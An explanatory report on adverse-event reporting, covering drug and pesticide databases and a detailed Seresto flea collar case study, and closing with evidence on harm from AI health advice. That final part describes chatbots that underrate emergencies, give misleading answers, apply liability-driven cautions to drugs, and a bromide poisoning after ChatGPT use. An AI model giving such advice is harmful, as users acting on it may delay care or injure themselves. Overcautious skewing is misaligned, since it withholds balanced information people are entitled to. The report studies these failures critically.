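However, the study included only drugs with at least 1,000 reports, so a drug whose reports fell off early was less likely to qualify. It also had no data on how much each drug was used. If use doubles while reports stay level, reports per user have halved, which is the Weber effect in another form. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study that adjusted for use and found no such pattern. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, a company with its own platform for analyzing FDA's data, so they had some interest in showing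 that the data are reliable.

A decline in reports can also mean that fewer people are being harmed. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used a program that monitored all patients on iguratimod, an arthritis drug, instead of waiting for reports. Reactions were most frequent just after launch and fell significantly after the company warned doctors about the risks.

An early surge in reports about a new pesticide can reflect real harm. Imprelis drew thousands of reports within about a year of its approval, and it was killing trees. Comparing a new product's reports with those older products drew at the same age is fairer than dismissing a surge as attention to a new product.

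### Publicity and changes in the rules

News of a danger can also prompt reports. After the FDA issued an alert about the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, its researchers saw a large increase in reports of muscle breakdown from related drugs. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) gives this as one of several examples, then tests whether such surges are typical.

The study compared reports before and after FDA alerts on 100 drugs. For 43 of them, it could also make the comparison for a sham alert, dated five quarters before the real one, when there had been no alert. Reports rose by at least half over the following two quarters for seven of the 43 drugs after the real alert and for seven after the sham one. Reports of the specific harms named in the alerts fell by a median of 5% over a year after a real alert and rose by a median of 59% after a sham one.

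The sham dates make a poor comparison, though. The year after a sham alert ends at the real alert, and FDA may well have issued the real alert because reports were climbing. The 5% fall is better evidence, since it is hard to reconcile with a general surge. But many of these alerts were aimed at doctors, while a television story about dead pets reaches the owners, who are most likely to complain about a pesticide.

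An analyst can check for this by comparing the date of each incident, which EPA's database gives, with the date EPA heard about it, which may be much later. If a news story brings in a wave of reports about pets that fell ill three years ago, the story has uncovered old cases, which may still be real, but the product has not suddenly become more dangerous.

Changes in the law, like publicity, can increase the number of reports. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* found that German reports about medicines for attention disorders rose between 2017 and 2018. It attributes the rise mainly to new European rules that required companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions. Anyone studying a trend in reports therefore needs to know when the reporting rules changed.

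### Duplicates and aggregate reports

Duplicates are common even in well-funded systems. *A disproportionality analysis of FDA adverse event reporting system (FAERS) events* removed 2.2 million duplicates from 16.2 million American drug reports, or 14%. Duplicates distort the statistics most when there are few reports. If a victim, a poison center and a state agency all report the same seizure, one case is counted as three, which meets the minimum number for a signal.

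Duplicates in EPA's database probably inflate the count of severe harms more than the count of minor ones. EPA enters each update separately, and deaths require more updates, so one death could appear four times while a rash appears once.

Aggregate reports cause a bigger problem. They cover about 94% of the incidents that companies report but do not list symptoms, so nobody can use them to calculate a ratio for seizures. According to EPA's *Incident Data System (IDS) User Guide* (2023), users can search individual reports by state, county and city, but not aggregate ones, so a cluster of mild rashes in one town would not show up.

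EPA could tell from aggregate counts that something was wrong with the spot-on treatments, but aggregate reports on pets do not even give the species. When EPA obtained the details in 2009, its veterinarians found that products meant for dogs were harming cats, and that small dogs had more trouble than large ones with some products. EPA responded by seeking clearer labels and narrower weight ranges for each dose, remedies it could not have identified from the aggregate counts.

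### What the public database has yielded

When EPA put its incident data online in July 2023, it left out anything over ten years old because product labels may have changed since. It warned, as it usually does, that the data were unverified, and added that it lacked the resources to answer individual questions. A row in the database can cover several incidents, so counting rows will give the wrong total, and a row's description may not apply to every incident it covers.

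A better count takes a lot of work. For *Human acute poisoning incidents associated with neonicotinoid pesticides* (2024), Sass and Raichel of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, read each entry for 2018 to 2022 on neonicotinoids, which include imidacloprid. They removed duplicates, deliberate poisonings and cases that plainly had another cause, such as a plane crash. They kept cases where people may have ignored the label, because people do use these products that way.

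The researchers counted 842 people harmed outside work, about 70% of them by imidacloprid. Most of the incidents came from use around the home, on lawns, pets or bed bugs. The researchers classed 740 of the 842 cases (88%) as moderate. In three entries a company had coded a seizure as moderate, and the researchers changed these to major.

The 88% probably says more about EPA's rule than about the insecticides, since companies can report mild cases as bare counts.

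The entries were often too vague to analyze further. One from Bayer lists the symptoms of 21 moderate and five major cases as "paraesthesia, oedema, skin change, etc.," with no count for each symptom.

The database also contained four reported deaths. Sass and Raichel asked EPA for the full reports in July 2023 and received redacted copies 15 months later. None of them establishes that an insecticide was the cause:

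- Two people died after re-entering a home soon after a bed bug treatment, one of them several months later. The treatment had used heat as well as an insecticide.
- An elderly woman died after her daughter had used a garden spray near her. She already had heart failure, kidney failure and Parkinson's disease.
- A man dropped dead behind a housing block for the elderly where the management sprayed every week. The caller did not know what had killed him.

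The last report also mentions at least a dozen residents with headaches or breathing trouble. These cases may be a better lead than the death, because investigators could still examine the residents and test the building.

Sass and Raichel call the frequency of the poisonings "surprisingly high" and want EPA to cancel unsafe products and unnecessary uses. Their incident counts alone cannot support these conclusions, because the study has no sales figures and does not compare neonicotinoids with the insecticides people would use instead, which might be worse. The researchers also rely on evidence such as studies of brain development in rats. The counts do identify products and uses that deserve a closer look, though they probably miss some, since most victims never report.

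### Active surveillance in France

France has a program called phytopharmacovigilance, which adds active surveillance to the reports that companies and others send in. Laboratory tests can add further evidence, as they do in the records of SAGIR, a French network that monitors disease in wildlife. *Field evidence of bird poisonings by imidacloprid-treated seeds* used SAGIR's records from 1995 to 2014 to study incidents in which a laboratory had tested dead animals for imidacloprid. There were never more than ten such incidents a year, too few for most statistics. But 73% of them happened in autumn, and confirmed cases were most frequent in the months when farmers sow cereals and other crops whose seeds they could treat with imidacloprid. A typical autumn incident involved three animals, compared with one in spring.

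The match with the sowing season makes the seeds a more plausible cause, and the researchers could see it without sales figures. But laboratories could test only the dead birds that people found, and foxes may eat many before anyone finds them. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to search a random sample of fields after sowing, some with treated seed and some without, and count the dead birds in each.

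## The Seresto flea collar as a case study

Imidacloprid is also one of the two insecticides in Seresto, a collar that protects a dog or cat from fleas and ticks for eight months. The other is flumethrin. EPA registered the collar in March 2012, and Bayer began selling it in January 2013. Elanco acquired the collar in August 2020 when it bought Bayer's animal health business. By 2022 the two companies had sold nearly 34 million collars in the United States, and EPA had received reports of over 98,000 incidents, including 2,500 pet deaths.

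Those totals come from the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy's *Seresto Flea and Tick Collars* (2022). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote it as a case against the collar and called on EPA to begin cancelling the registration. It is still the fullest account of what EPA knew, because it quotes many internal EPA documents. EPA's publications and its Inspector General support many of the report's facts, though not always its conclusions.

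Each report is an allegation. For example, according to Pet Poison Helpline's *Response Statement*, the company must report an illness in a dog wearing the collar even if the cause was a piece of tennis ball blocking the dog's bowel.

Many pets would also have died while wearing the collar even if it were harmless. If dogs and cats live for 12 years on average, and every collar stayed on for its full eight months, about 1.9 million of the 34 million wearers would have died in that time anyway. If the collar had killed another 10,000, the total would have risen by only about half a percent. The 2,500 reported deaths therefore do not show whether the collar is dangerous.

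### The signal in 2015

EPA first looked into the collar in 2015, after NBC News asked about it. It compared the incidents reported for flea and tick products from January 2012 to July 2015. Seresto had 58% more than the next product, although it had not been on sale for the first year of that period. EPA then calculated the odds that an incident was fatal or severe, and Seresto was among the three worst products. Finally, it used sales figures to compare those three:

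| Seresto's rate, adjusted for sales | Compared with the second-worst product | Compared with the third-worst product |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | Nearly 3 times | Nearly 21 times |
| Deaths and major incidents | Nearly 5 times | Over 35 times |

The other two products were spot-on treatments. House subcommittee staff do not say what EPA counted as one unit sold. If EPA counted each monthly dose as one unit, the ratios should be divided by eight, because a collar lasts eight months. Seresto's rate of deaths and major incidents would then be about 0.6 times that of the second product and 4.4 times that of the third. The staff also describe both spot-ons as Bayer products, but one was Frontline, which Merial made, so it is not entirely clear which products EPA compared.

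A second EPA comparison, in 2016, showed smaller differences. Seresto's rate of reported deaths was about 70% higher than the overall rate for Bayer's other flea and tick products, and its combined rate of deaths and major incidents was 150% higher.

Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency was studying the same American reports because Bayer had applied to sell the collar in Canada. It found 36 to 65 incidents per 10,000 collars sold, including three to five deaths or major incidents. Its threshold for investigating a product was one incident per 10,000. The 15 pet collars then registered in Canada averaged 0.07 incidents per 10,000, so Seresto's rate was 500 to 900 times theirs.

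That ratio probably exaggerates the danger. If the 0.07 rests on Canadian reports, some of the gap exists because Americans report pesticide incidents much more often than Canadians do. Spot-ons in the United States may be a fairer comparison. They averaged 1.6 incidents per 10,000 doses in 2008, or about 13 per 10,000 pets treated monthly for eight months. By that measure, Seresto's incident rate was roughly three to five times that of the average spot-on, which is still a good reason to investigate.

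### Four reviews of the deaths

The Canadian regulator did investigate, reviewing 961 of the most serious pet cases. It judged that the collar had probably or possibly caused 737 of them, or 77%. Nearly 80% of those 737 animals had skin problems, and 10% died or were put down. The regulator also reviewed 106 moderate or major cases in people and judged that the collar had probably or possibly caused 88. About 40% of the people affected had only opened the package and put the collar on their pet.

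Reviewers disagreed most about the deaths. In 2016, EPA checked Canada's work by reviewing the same 251 deaths, and it blamed the collar more often. Elanco later reached a very different result, as did EPA in 2023 when it reviewed a later set of deaths. *Seresto Pet Flea and Tick Collars Still on the Market*, from the animal blood bank Hemopet, gives the figures from the 2023 review.

| Reviewer | Deaths reviewed | Deaths attributed to the collar | Standard |
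|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2016 | 251 | 84 (33%) | Probably or possibly |
| EPA, 2016 | The same 251 | 113 (45%) | Probably or possibly |
| Elanco | 2,340, up to June 2021 | 12 (0.5%) | Probably or possibly |
| EPA, 2023 | 1,477, from 2016 to 2020 | 13 (0.9%) | Probably or definitely |

The two EPA results are less contradictory than they look, because the 2023 figure excludes deaths that the collar only possibly caused. The published figures for 2016 combine "probably" and "possibly." If all 113 deaths were in the "possibly" group, EPA would have counted none of them under its 2023 standard. EPA therefore did not find that the collar had killed 45% of these pets.

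The two reviews also covered different deaths with different records. For the early years, Bayer had given EPA a description of each case. Companies had reported 381 deaths by the end of 2015, and subcommittee staff do not explain how the regulators came to review 251 of them. If the regulators chose the best-documented cases, the share attributed to the collar could be higher than for deaths in general. The later records often lacked key details. Hemopet quotes EPA's complaint that some said only that an owner put a collar on a pet and the pet later died. Even if the collar had caused such a death, a reviewer could not call it the probable cause on that evidence.

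But case selection cannot explain Elanco's result. The 2,340 deaths it assessed were all those reported up to June 2021, so they should include the 251 that the regulators reviewed. Canada attributed 84 of the 251 to the collar and EPA attributed 113, but Elanco attributed only 12 of the 2,340. Elanco must have rejected at least 72 deaths that Canada accepted and at least 101 that EPA accepted.

Much of this disagreement was about toxicology. Elanco held that safety studies of the two insecticides did not support the claim that the collar could seriously harm an animal. A reviewer who starts from that view will look for another cause in nearly every case. The Canadian regulator thought that the symptoms and their timing fit the studies, and remarked that such a good fit was uncommon.

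There was also reason to doubt that the studies could rule out serious harm. California's pesticide regulator had found that the safety studies on adult dogs and cats greatly underestimated exposure to one of the insecticides. EPA's product manager for Seresto thought studies of this kind used too few animals and relied on breeds known to be hardy. A 2017 EPA assessment found that dogs were sensitive to imidacloprid at doses seven times lower than those toxic to rats and mice.

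Elanco also had a financial interest in the answer, and it paid the outside consultants whose analysis it relied on. But EPA's 2023 *Seresto Pet Collar Review*, which the FDA helped with, partly supports Elanco. EPA found that the deaths the collar probably or definitely caused all involved strangulation or injury rather than poisoning, often because the collar's release mechanism had failed.

The evidence is better for illnesses that pets survived, because some owners put the collar back on a pet that had recovered and the symptoms returned. In a 2018 report that Hemopet quotes from EPA's database, an 18-week-old puppy became very lethargic within hours of getting a new collar and recovered a few hours after the owner took it off. About a week later the owner put it back on, and the puppy was lethargic again within an hour. EPA noted the same pattern in some of the moderate and severe cases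 it reviewed. One such case could be a coincidence, but several are strong evidence that the collar makes some pets ill.

### What the counts left out

EPA's rule lets companies report harm to pets as quarterly counts, even when a pet has died. Bayer described individual Seresto cases until 2015 or 2016 because EPA had asked it to. After that it sent only counts. From 2012 to early 2019, Bayer reported more than 1,300 deaths, while owners and veterinarians reported eight directly to EPA, so the agency depended almost entirely on the company for information about deaths.

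EPA received 148 death reports for the collar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 87 in the same quarter a year earlier. An EPA scientist wrote that no other product showed this trend. But EPA would also have needed current sales figures to judge whether the collar had become more dangerous or only more popular.

The counts also did not show how the animals died. A cat that strangled when its collar caught on a branch counted the same as a cat that died after convulsions. The first death is a reason to improve the release mechanism, and the second might be a reason to lower the dose or ban the collar. Bayer sold the dog and cat collars under a single registration, and the counts did not give the species, so EPA could not tell whether the problem was mainly with cats. According to a 2020 internal EPA briefing quoted by the agency's Office of Inspector General, the lack of detail made "identifying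 any mitigation difficult."

### Eleven months without reports

EPA received no Seresto reports from Bayer or Elanco, not even counts, from April 2020 until March 2021. Bayer owned the collar for the first four months of that period and Elanco for the rest, and Elanco was sending EPA reports about its other products during that time.

House subcommittee staff mention the gap in their summary without giving a reason. A footnote near the end, citing EPA emails, attributes it to a misunderstanding about how and when to submit reports during the pandemic. This explanation is much more innocent than a reader of the summary would expect. The misunderstanding doesn't excuse the companies, since the law still required the reports, but nothing published shows that they meant to hide them.

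The gap also reflects badly on EPA. Seresto had more reported incidents than any other flea and tick product, and anyone checking would easily notice a missing quarterly report. The staff describe no attempt by EPA to demand the reports. Instead, an EPA scientist followed a Facebook group for owners who blamed the collar, and mostly saw accounts of seizures, tremors, vomiting and loss of appetite. Those posts were more informative than Bayer's counts, although members read one another's stories and may come to describe their pets' symptoms in similar ways.

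Elanco submitted thousands of overdue reports only after USA Today and Investigate Midwest, a nonprofit newsroom, published a story about the collar on March 2, 2021. Later that month, a consultant for the company told EPA that reported deaths had fallen from 384 in 2019 to 165 in 2020. The consultant cited the Weber effect, a supposed early peak in reports about a new product, but EPA had approved the collar nine years earlier. Bayer had used the same argument in 2015 and 2019, although reported deaths had risen every year.

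In March 2021, Elanco received over 200 reports of pet deaths, more than in all of 2020. The collar cannot have become that much more dangerous in a month, so publicity must have caused most of the increase. This suggests that many owners whose pets had died earlier had not known where to complain, or had not suspected the collar until they read about it.

### Canada refused and EPA waited

Canada's regulator considered three steps short of keeping the collar off the market and rejected them all. Warnings on the label would not stop pets from falling ill. A press release asking for reports would only bring in more data, and the regulator already had enough. A weaker collar might be safer, but nobody knew what dose would be safe. In April 2016 the regulator recommended refusal, and its managers agreed.

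According to the House subcommittee staff, a rate above one incident per 10,000 collars sold only triggered an investigation, and Canada also based its refusal on the case reviews and the toxicology. The Inspector General later wrote that Canada turned the collar down because it exceeded that rate, which seems too simple.

EPA received the Canadian analysis in July 2016. According to an internal briefing that September, EPA's own review left "largely the same overall impressions." The agency decided to collect more data before considering further action, but it then collected less, because by the end of that year Bayer was no longer describing individual cases.

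Canada only had to refuse an application for a product that no Canadian shop sold. To remove Seresto from the American market, EPA would have had to begin formal cancellation proceedings against a popular product and weigh its benefits, including protection from ticks that carry Lyme disease. This difference helps explain why EPA did not cancel the registration, but not why it let the case descriptions stop. It had the power to require them by letter, and finally did so in April 2021.

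In 2019 EPA asked Bayer to register the dog and cat collars separately so that it could tell their incidents apart. Bayer refused because of the extra fees and paperwork, and EPA's product manager thanked the company for considering it. EPA also suggested a new warning label. Bayer replied that the data on neurological incidents did not justify one, although it had added neurological risks to the German label. Elanco gave EPA much the same answer in March 2021.

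Some EPA staff were unhappy about this. In a letter after its hearing on the collar, the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2022) quotes an official who wrote in May 2019 that it was his "strong opinion" that EPA should act to protect pets. A whistleblower told the subcommittee that in 2017 a scientist, on a senior official's orders, told two colleagues to stop raising their concerns by email. The emails are good evidence that EPA staff knew about the problem and disagreed about what to do, but they don't settle whether the collar was killing pets.

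### The case for the collar

Elanco's chief executive, Jeffrey Simmons, told the subcommittee in June 2022 that there was no link between the collar's active ingredients and any pet's death. He called the collar safe and its risk reasonable. Many veterinarians sided with him. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Seresto collars remain in spotlight after hearing* reports that toxicologists at Pet Poison Helpline had reviewed the collar's safety and concluded that its benefits outweighed an "extremely rare risk of a serious adverse event."

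The company was right that a large number of reports does not prove a large risk. Most of the reported effects were mild. Investigate Midwest's *EPA rules popular flea and tick collar Seresto stays on the market* (2023) describes EPA's review of 49,000 dog cases and 16,000 cat cases. Itching was the most common complaint for dogs, at 54% of cases, followed by lethargy and loss of appetite at about 10% each. Among the cats, 32% had changes to the hair where the collar sat. Convulsions and other severe signs were much less common, and about as frequent as for two other Elanco products.

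Even so, a product can be as safe as its maker's other products and still be more dangerous than competing products. EPA also concluded that the rate of reported deaths was similar to that for other pet products it reviewed. This is harder to reconcile with its 2016 finding that Seresto's rate was 70% higher than for Bayer's other products. The years and the comparison products differed, so both findings may be correct. EPA's public summary of the later review does not mention the earlier one.

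Elanco's argument for leaving the label alone was weaker. A company can tell owners to take a collar off a pet that starts to tremble even if it doesn't believe the collar kills pets. The warning costs little to add, and EPA's evidence that some pets improved without the collar suggests it would help. It might not help every pet, since Canada's reviewers found that some kept getting worse after their owners removed the collar.

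### EPA's decision in 2023

On July 13, 2023, EPA (2023) announced that the collar still met the legal standard and could stay on sale. It rejected a petition to cancel the registration from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, which had drawn more than 5,400 comments. By November 2022, the center's *Newly Obtained EPA Documents Reveal Seresto Flea Collars Now Linked to More* had counted 100,592 reports of harm to pets, including 2,698 deaths, and 894 reports of harm to people.

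EPA limited the approval to five years and attached conditions, which Elanco accepted:

- The label must describe common side effects and tell owners to remove the collar and report the problem if they occur.
- Dog and cat collars must have separate registrations.
- Elanco must send detailed incident reports and sales figures every year, and follow up on deaths.
- It must study whether a different release mechanism would prevent strangulation.

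Bayer had refused the first two in 2019. The third goes well beyond the general rule, which does not require companies to call anyone back. Elanco must now try to find out about a pet's earlier illnesses, other medicines and previous use of the collar, and arrange a post-mortem where there is a medical reason for one. The company must also fill in the field on the reporting form that describes what happened.

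These conditions should make the next review much better than the last, but they came ten years after the collar went on sale and apply to only one product. Elanco urged EPA to require the same of every flea and tick collar. That would suit Elanco, because its reports look worse if competitors record fewer details, but it would also help EPA compare products.

### The Inspector General's objection

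In February 2024 the EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that EPA had still not provided assurance that the collar was safe. It criticized how EPA had reached its decision but did not find that the collar was dangerous. EPA's plans for reviewing both insecticides had promised an assessment of their risk to pets, which EPA then did not carry out. Its managers and scientists told the investigators that they lacked the expertise and resources. EPA's pesticide office had two veterinarians, neither of whom had been hired to work full-time on pet products.

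EPA replied that its 2023 review was equivalent to the missing assessments. It had worked outside the normal process to get the data faster, so it had not put the review out for public comment. *Response to Planned Corrective Actions for Office of Inspector General Report* (O'Donnell, 2024) rejected that argument in August. O'Donnell, the Inspector General, accepted that EPA had consulted the FDA and imposed useful conditions. But he found nothing to support EPA's claim of equivalence, and objected that the public had not had a chance to comment on an assessment of the risk to pets. EPA had offered only to prepare a briefing on when it might finish reviewing flumethrin. The two sides do not appear to have announced any agreement since.

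EPA told Investigate Midwest that the new labels and reporting requirements were meant to keep useful products on sale while reducing the risk (*A federal watchdog told the EPA to determine whether Seresto pet collars*, 2024). In the long term, EPA would prefer to transfer regulation of about 600 products for pests on animals, including collars, to the FDA, which has many more veterinarians. The two agencies proposed this in February 2023, and EPA thought the transfer might require an act of Congress.

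Pet owners also sued Bayer and Elanco, claiming that the companies had failed to warn them of side effects. The companies agreed to pay $15 million, and Top Class Actions (2025) reported in January that a federal judge in Illinois had given final approval. The settlement comes to about 44 cents for each of the nearly 34 million collars sold by 2022. Because the case was settled, the court did not decide whether the collar had killed any pets.

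The collar's current approval expires on July 13, 2028, and Elanco must apply to renew it at least a year earlier. By then EPA should have several years of reports made under the new conditions, including the details about deaths that were often missing from the cases it reviewed in 2023.

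## Evidence of harm from AI advice in trials, conversation records and case reports

A chatbot company has a record of the conversation but doesn't know what happened to the user afterward. The evidence on harm from AI advice is therefore scattered across tests, trials, company records, medical case reports, lawsuits and news databases, and very little of it covers both the advice and the injury. EPA had the opposite problem with most of the pet deaths reported with the Seresto collar, because it didn't know what led up to them.

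*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. A wrong answer at that point can harm the user before any professional is involved.

### Tests of the answers alone

The easiest evidence to gather comes from giving a chatbot invented cases and grading its answers. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes such a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. A team led by Ashwin Ramaswamy wrote 60 cases, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The team ran every case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 conversations.

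*CARE-Bench* reports that ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home as more urgent than they were. The tool also displayed a suicide hotline number more reliably in lower-risk cases than when the user described a specific plan for self-harm.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 51.6% comes from only four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, and 33 of the resulting 64 answers were too mild. The test also made the tool choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people do not use the tool that way, because it is designed for a conversation with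 follow-up questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues put the same four cases to six other models. The error rate depended heavily on the format:

| How the case was written | How the model had to answer | Emergencies rated too mild |
|---|---|---|
| Original test wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% |

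In every free-text failure, the model had recommended same-day care. The graders had to use a four-point scale, and they scored this as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now." For someone whose asthma is getting worse, a same-day appointment may still be too late, but it is much better advice than waiting until tomorrow. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results show that the measured rate is unstable. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers could not test it in their region, where it was unavailable.

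HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* summarizes a broader test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok on common medical questions. Reviewers found nearly half of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, meaning inaccurate or misleading. The questions included topics known to attract misinformation, so the share of problematic answers in everyday use may well be lower.

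These tests resemble the laboratory studies a pesticide company submits before sale. They may show that a product can cause harm, but nobody in them acts on the advice.

### Trials in which people use the chatbot

The results change a great deal when a person uses the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios and asked them to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

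When the models were given the full scenario without a human user, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

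The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. A company that tests its model on complete, well-written cases will miss both problems. Having a second model play the patient did not help much either, because its results only weakly predicted those of real people.

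Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The participants were not ill, so a bad choice had no consequences for them. The control group also did poorly and tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots did not help people choose the right care, but it does not show that they led people to make more dangerous choices than a web search would have.

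Many people say they follow a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems.

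However, 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about their hobbies, also said they had followed advice. Some of the 75.6% must therefore reflect a general readiness to say yes, or harmless advice, such as trying a new recipe. Luettgau and colleagues also had to rely on what people said. A later experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), measured a decision with real consequences. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money, although giving to charity is very different from stopping a medicine.

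Luettgau and colleagues also estimated how often the advice was dangerous. An automated filter checked each message from GPT-4o before the participant saw it. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, just under 1%, would have received at least one such message.

The filter blocked those messages, as research ethics required, so nobody knows what the 22 people would have done. Every trial of this kind is limited in the same way, because researchers cannot knowingly give people dangerous advice to measure the harm, and they usually exclude people in crisis. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting difference in well-being between the advice groups and the control group, but they studied a single short conversation, not months of heavy use.

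### Trials with real patients

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, had 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms describe them to one of five versions of an agent built on the Gemini model. In 517 cases, clinicians who didn't know which lists came from the agent compared its list of possible diagnoses with lists from doctors who had read the same conversation. The agent's lists were significantly more accurate. Versions that interviewed the user also did better than one that left the user to decide what to mention, which fits what Bean and colleagues saw in their transcripts.

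The study also illustrates how rarely outcomes reach a developer. Google asked participants at the start and two weeks later whether a health care provider had given them a diagnosis. Only 1,228, about 9%, reported one. Many of the others may have recovered or never seen a doctor. Breda and colleagues had consenting volunteers and a built-in survey, neither of which an ordinary chatbot company has, but they still could not check the agent's answer against a clinician's for 91% of the conversations.

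*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ended its follow-up even earlier. It gave 5,960 American adults who were preparing for a doctor's appointment one of three versions of an AI assistant. Participants who used either of the two specialized versions were more likely to feel prepared, and clinicians rated the medical safety of all three similarly high. The study surveyed participants immediately after the conversation, so it could not measure whether the appointment went well or the patient got better.

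The most informative trial so far covered over 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment, then linked the chat logs to hospital records. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (baseline 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test (baseline 23%).

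Only 17% of the patients who had access used it. If the offer made no difference to the other 83%, the whole effect must come from the users, so the effect on each user is larger:

effect per user = effect of the offer ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

These changes matched the advice in the logs. The chatbot added a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability. The trial did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because a company is more likely to be blamed for a drug than for an unnecessary blood test.

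It is unclear whether any of this hurt the patients. Those with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the difference was barely significant and could mean that they went elsewhere. They also said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's instructions. This may have helped patients whose doctor was about to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic and harmed those who needed one, and Chen and colleagues do not claim to know which was more common.

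Even this trial was too small to detect rare injuries. Fewer than half of the visits included access to the chatbot, so probably fewer than 1,000 patients used it. If its advice seriously harmed one user in 10,000, the trial would most likely have included no such case. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. At the same hypothetical rate, 23,000 of them would be seriously harmed.

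Trials can measure medical outcomes when the AI advises clinicians instead of patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where some staff had help from a language model and others did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. An independent review of the adverse events found no sign of danger. The clinics gave the researchers a list of patients to follow, but no such list exists for people who ask a chatbot for medical advice on their own.

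### What company records count

Developers hold records of far more conversations than any trial could collect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these rates to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week in the first group and 560,000 in the second.

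These numbers do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Someone who was already planning suicide may tell a chatbot because there is nobody else to tell, and may be better off for it. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many of the 1.2 million would have been in the same state without the chatbot, and what happened to them afterwards.

The count also includes people who were never at risk. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. In an invented example, 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide. The detector catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of the other 999,000 users, which is 699 people. The total is 1,499, or 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's estimate. Yet nearly half of the people flagged are not planning suicide, and the detector misses 200 who are.

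The number of suicidal users who received a harmful reply would be a more useful figure, but OpenAI gave only a relative change. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65%, which could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. On especially difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations do not represent ordinary use. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who graded the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

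OpenAI also cautioned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable. A lower figure next year could therefore reflect safer users, a stricter definition or a different detector, and nobody outside the company can tell which without the definition and the data.

Company records are much better at supplying a denominator. EPA had to rely on sales figures for flea products, but a chatbot company can count how many people asked about stopping an antidepressant on a given day. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, already has a system called Clio that groups conversations by topic. But the records lack the numerator, which is the number of users who were harmed.

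### The man who ate bromide

The best-known medical case was published in 2025. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read that table salt was unhealthy and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced salt with sodium bromide he bought online. He told the doctors he had done this after consulting ChatGPT.

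His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, against a normal maximum of about 7. He became increasingly paranoid and began to hallucinate, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He recovered over three weeks of treatment.

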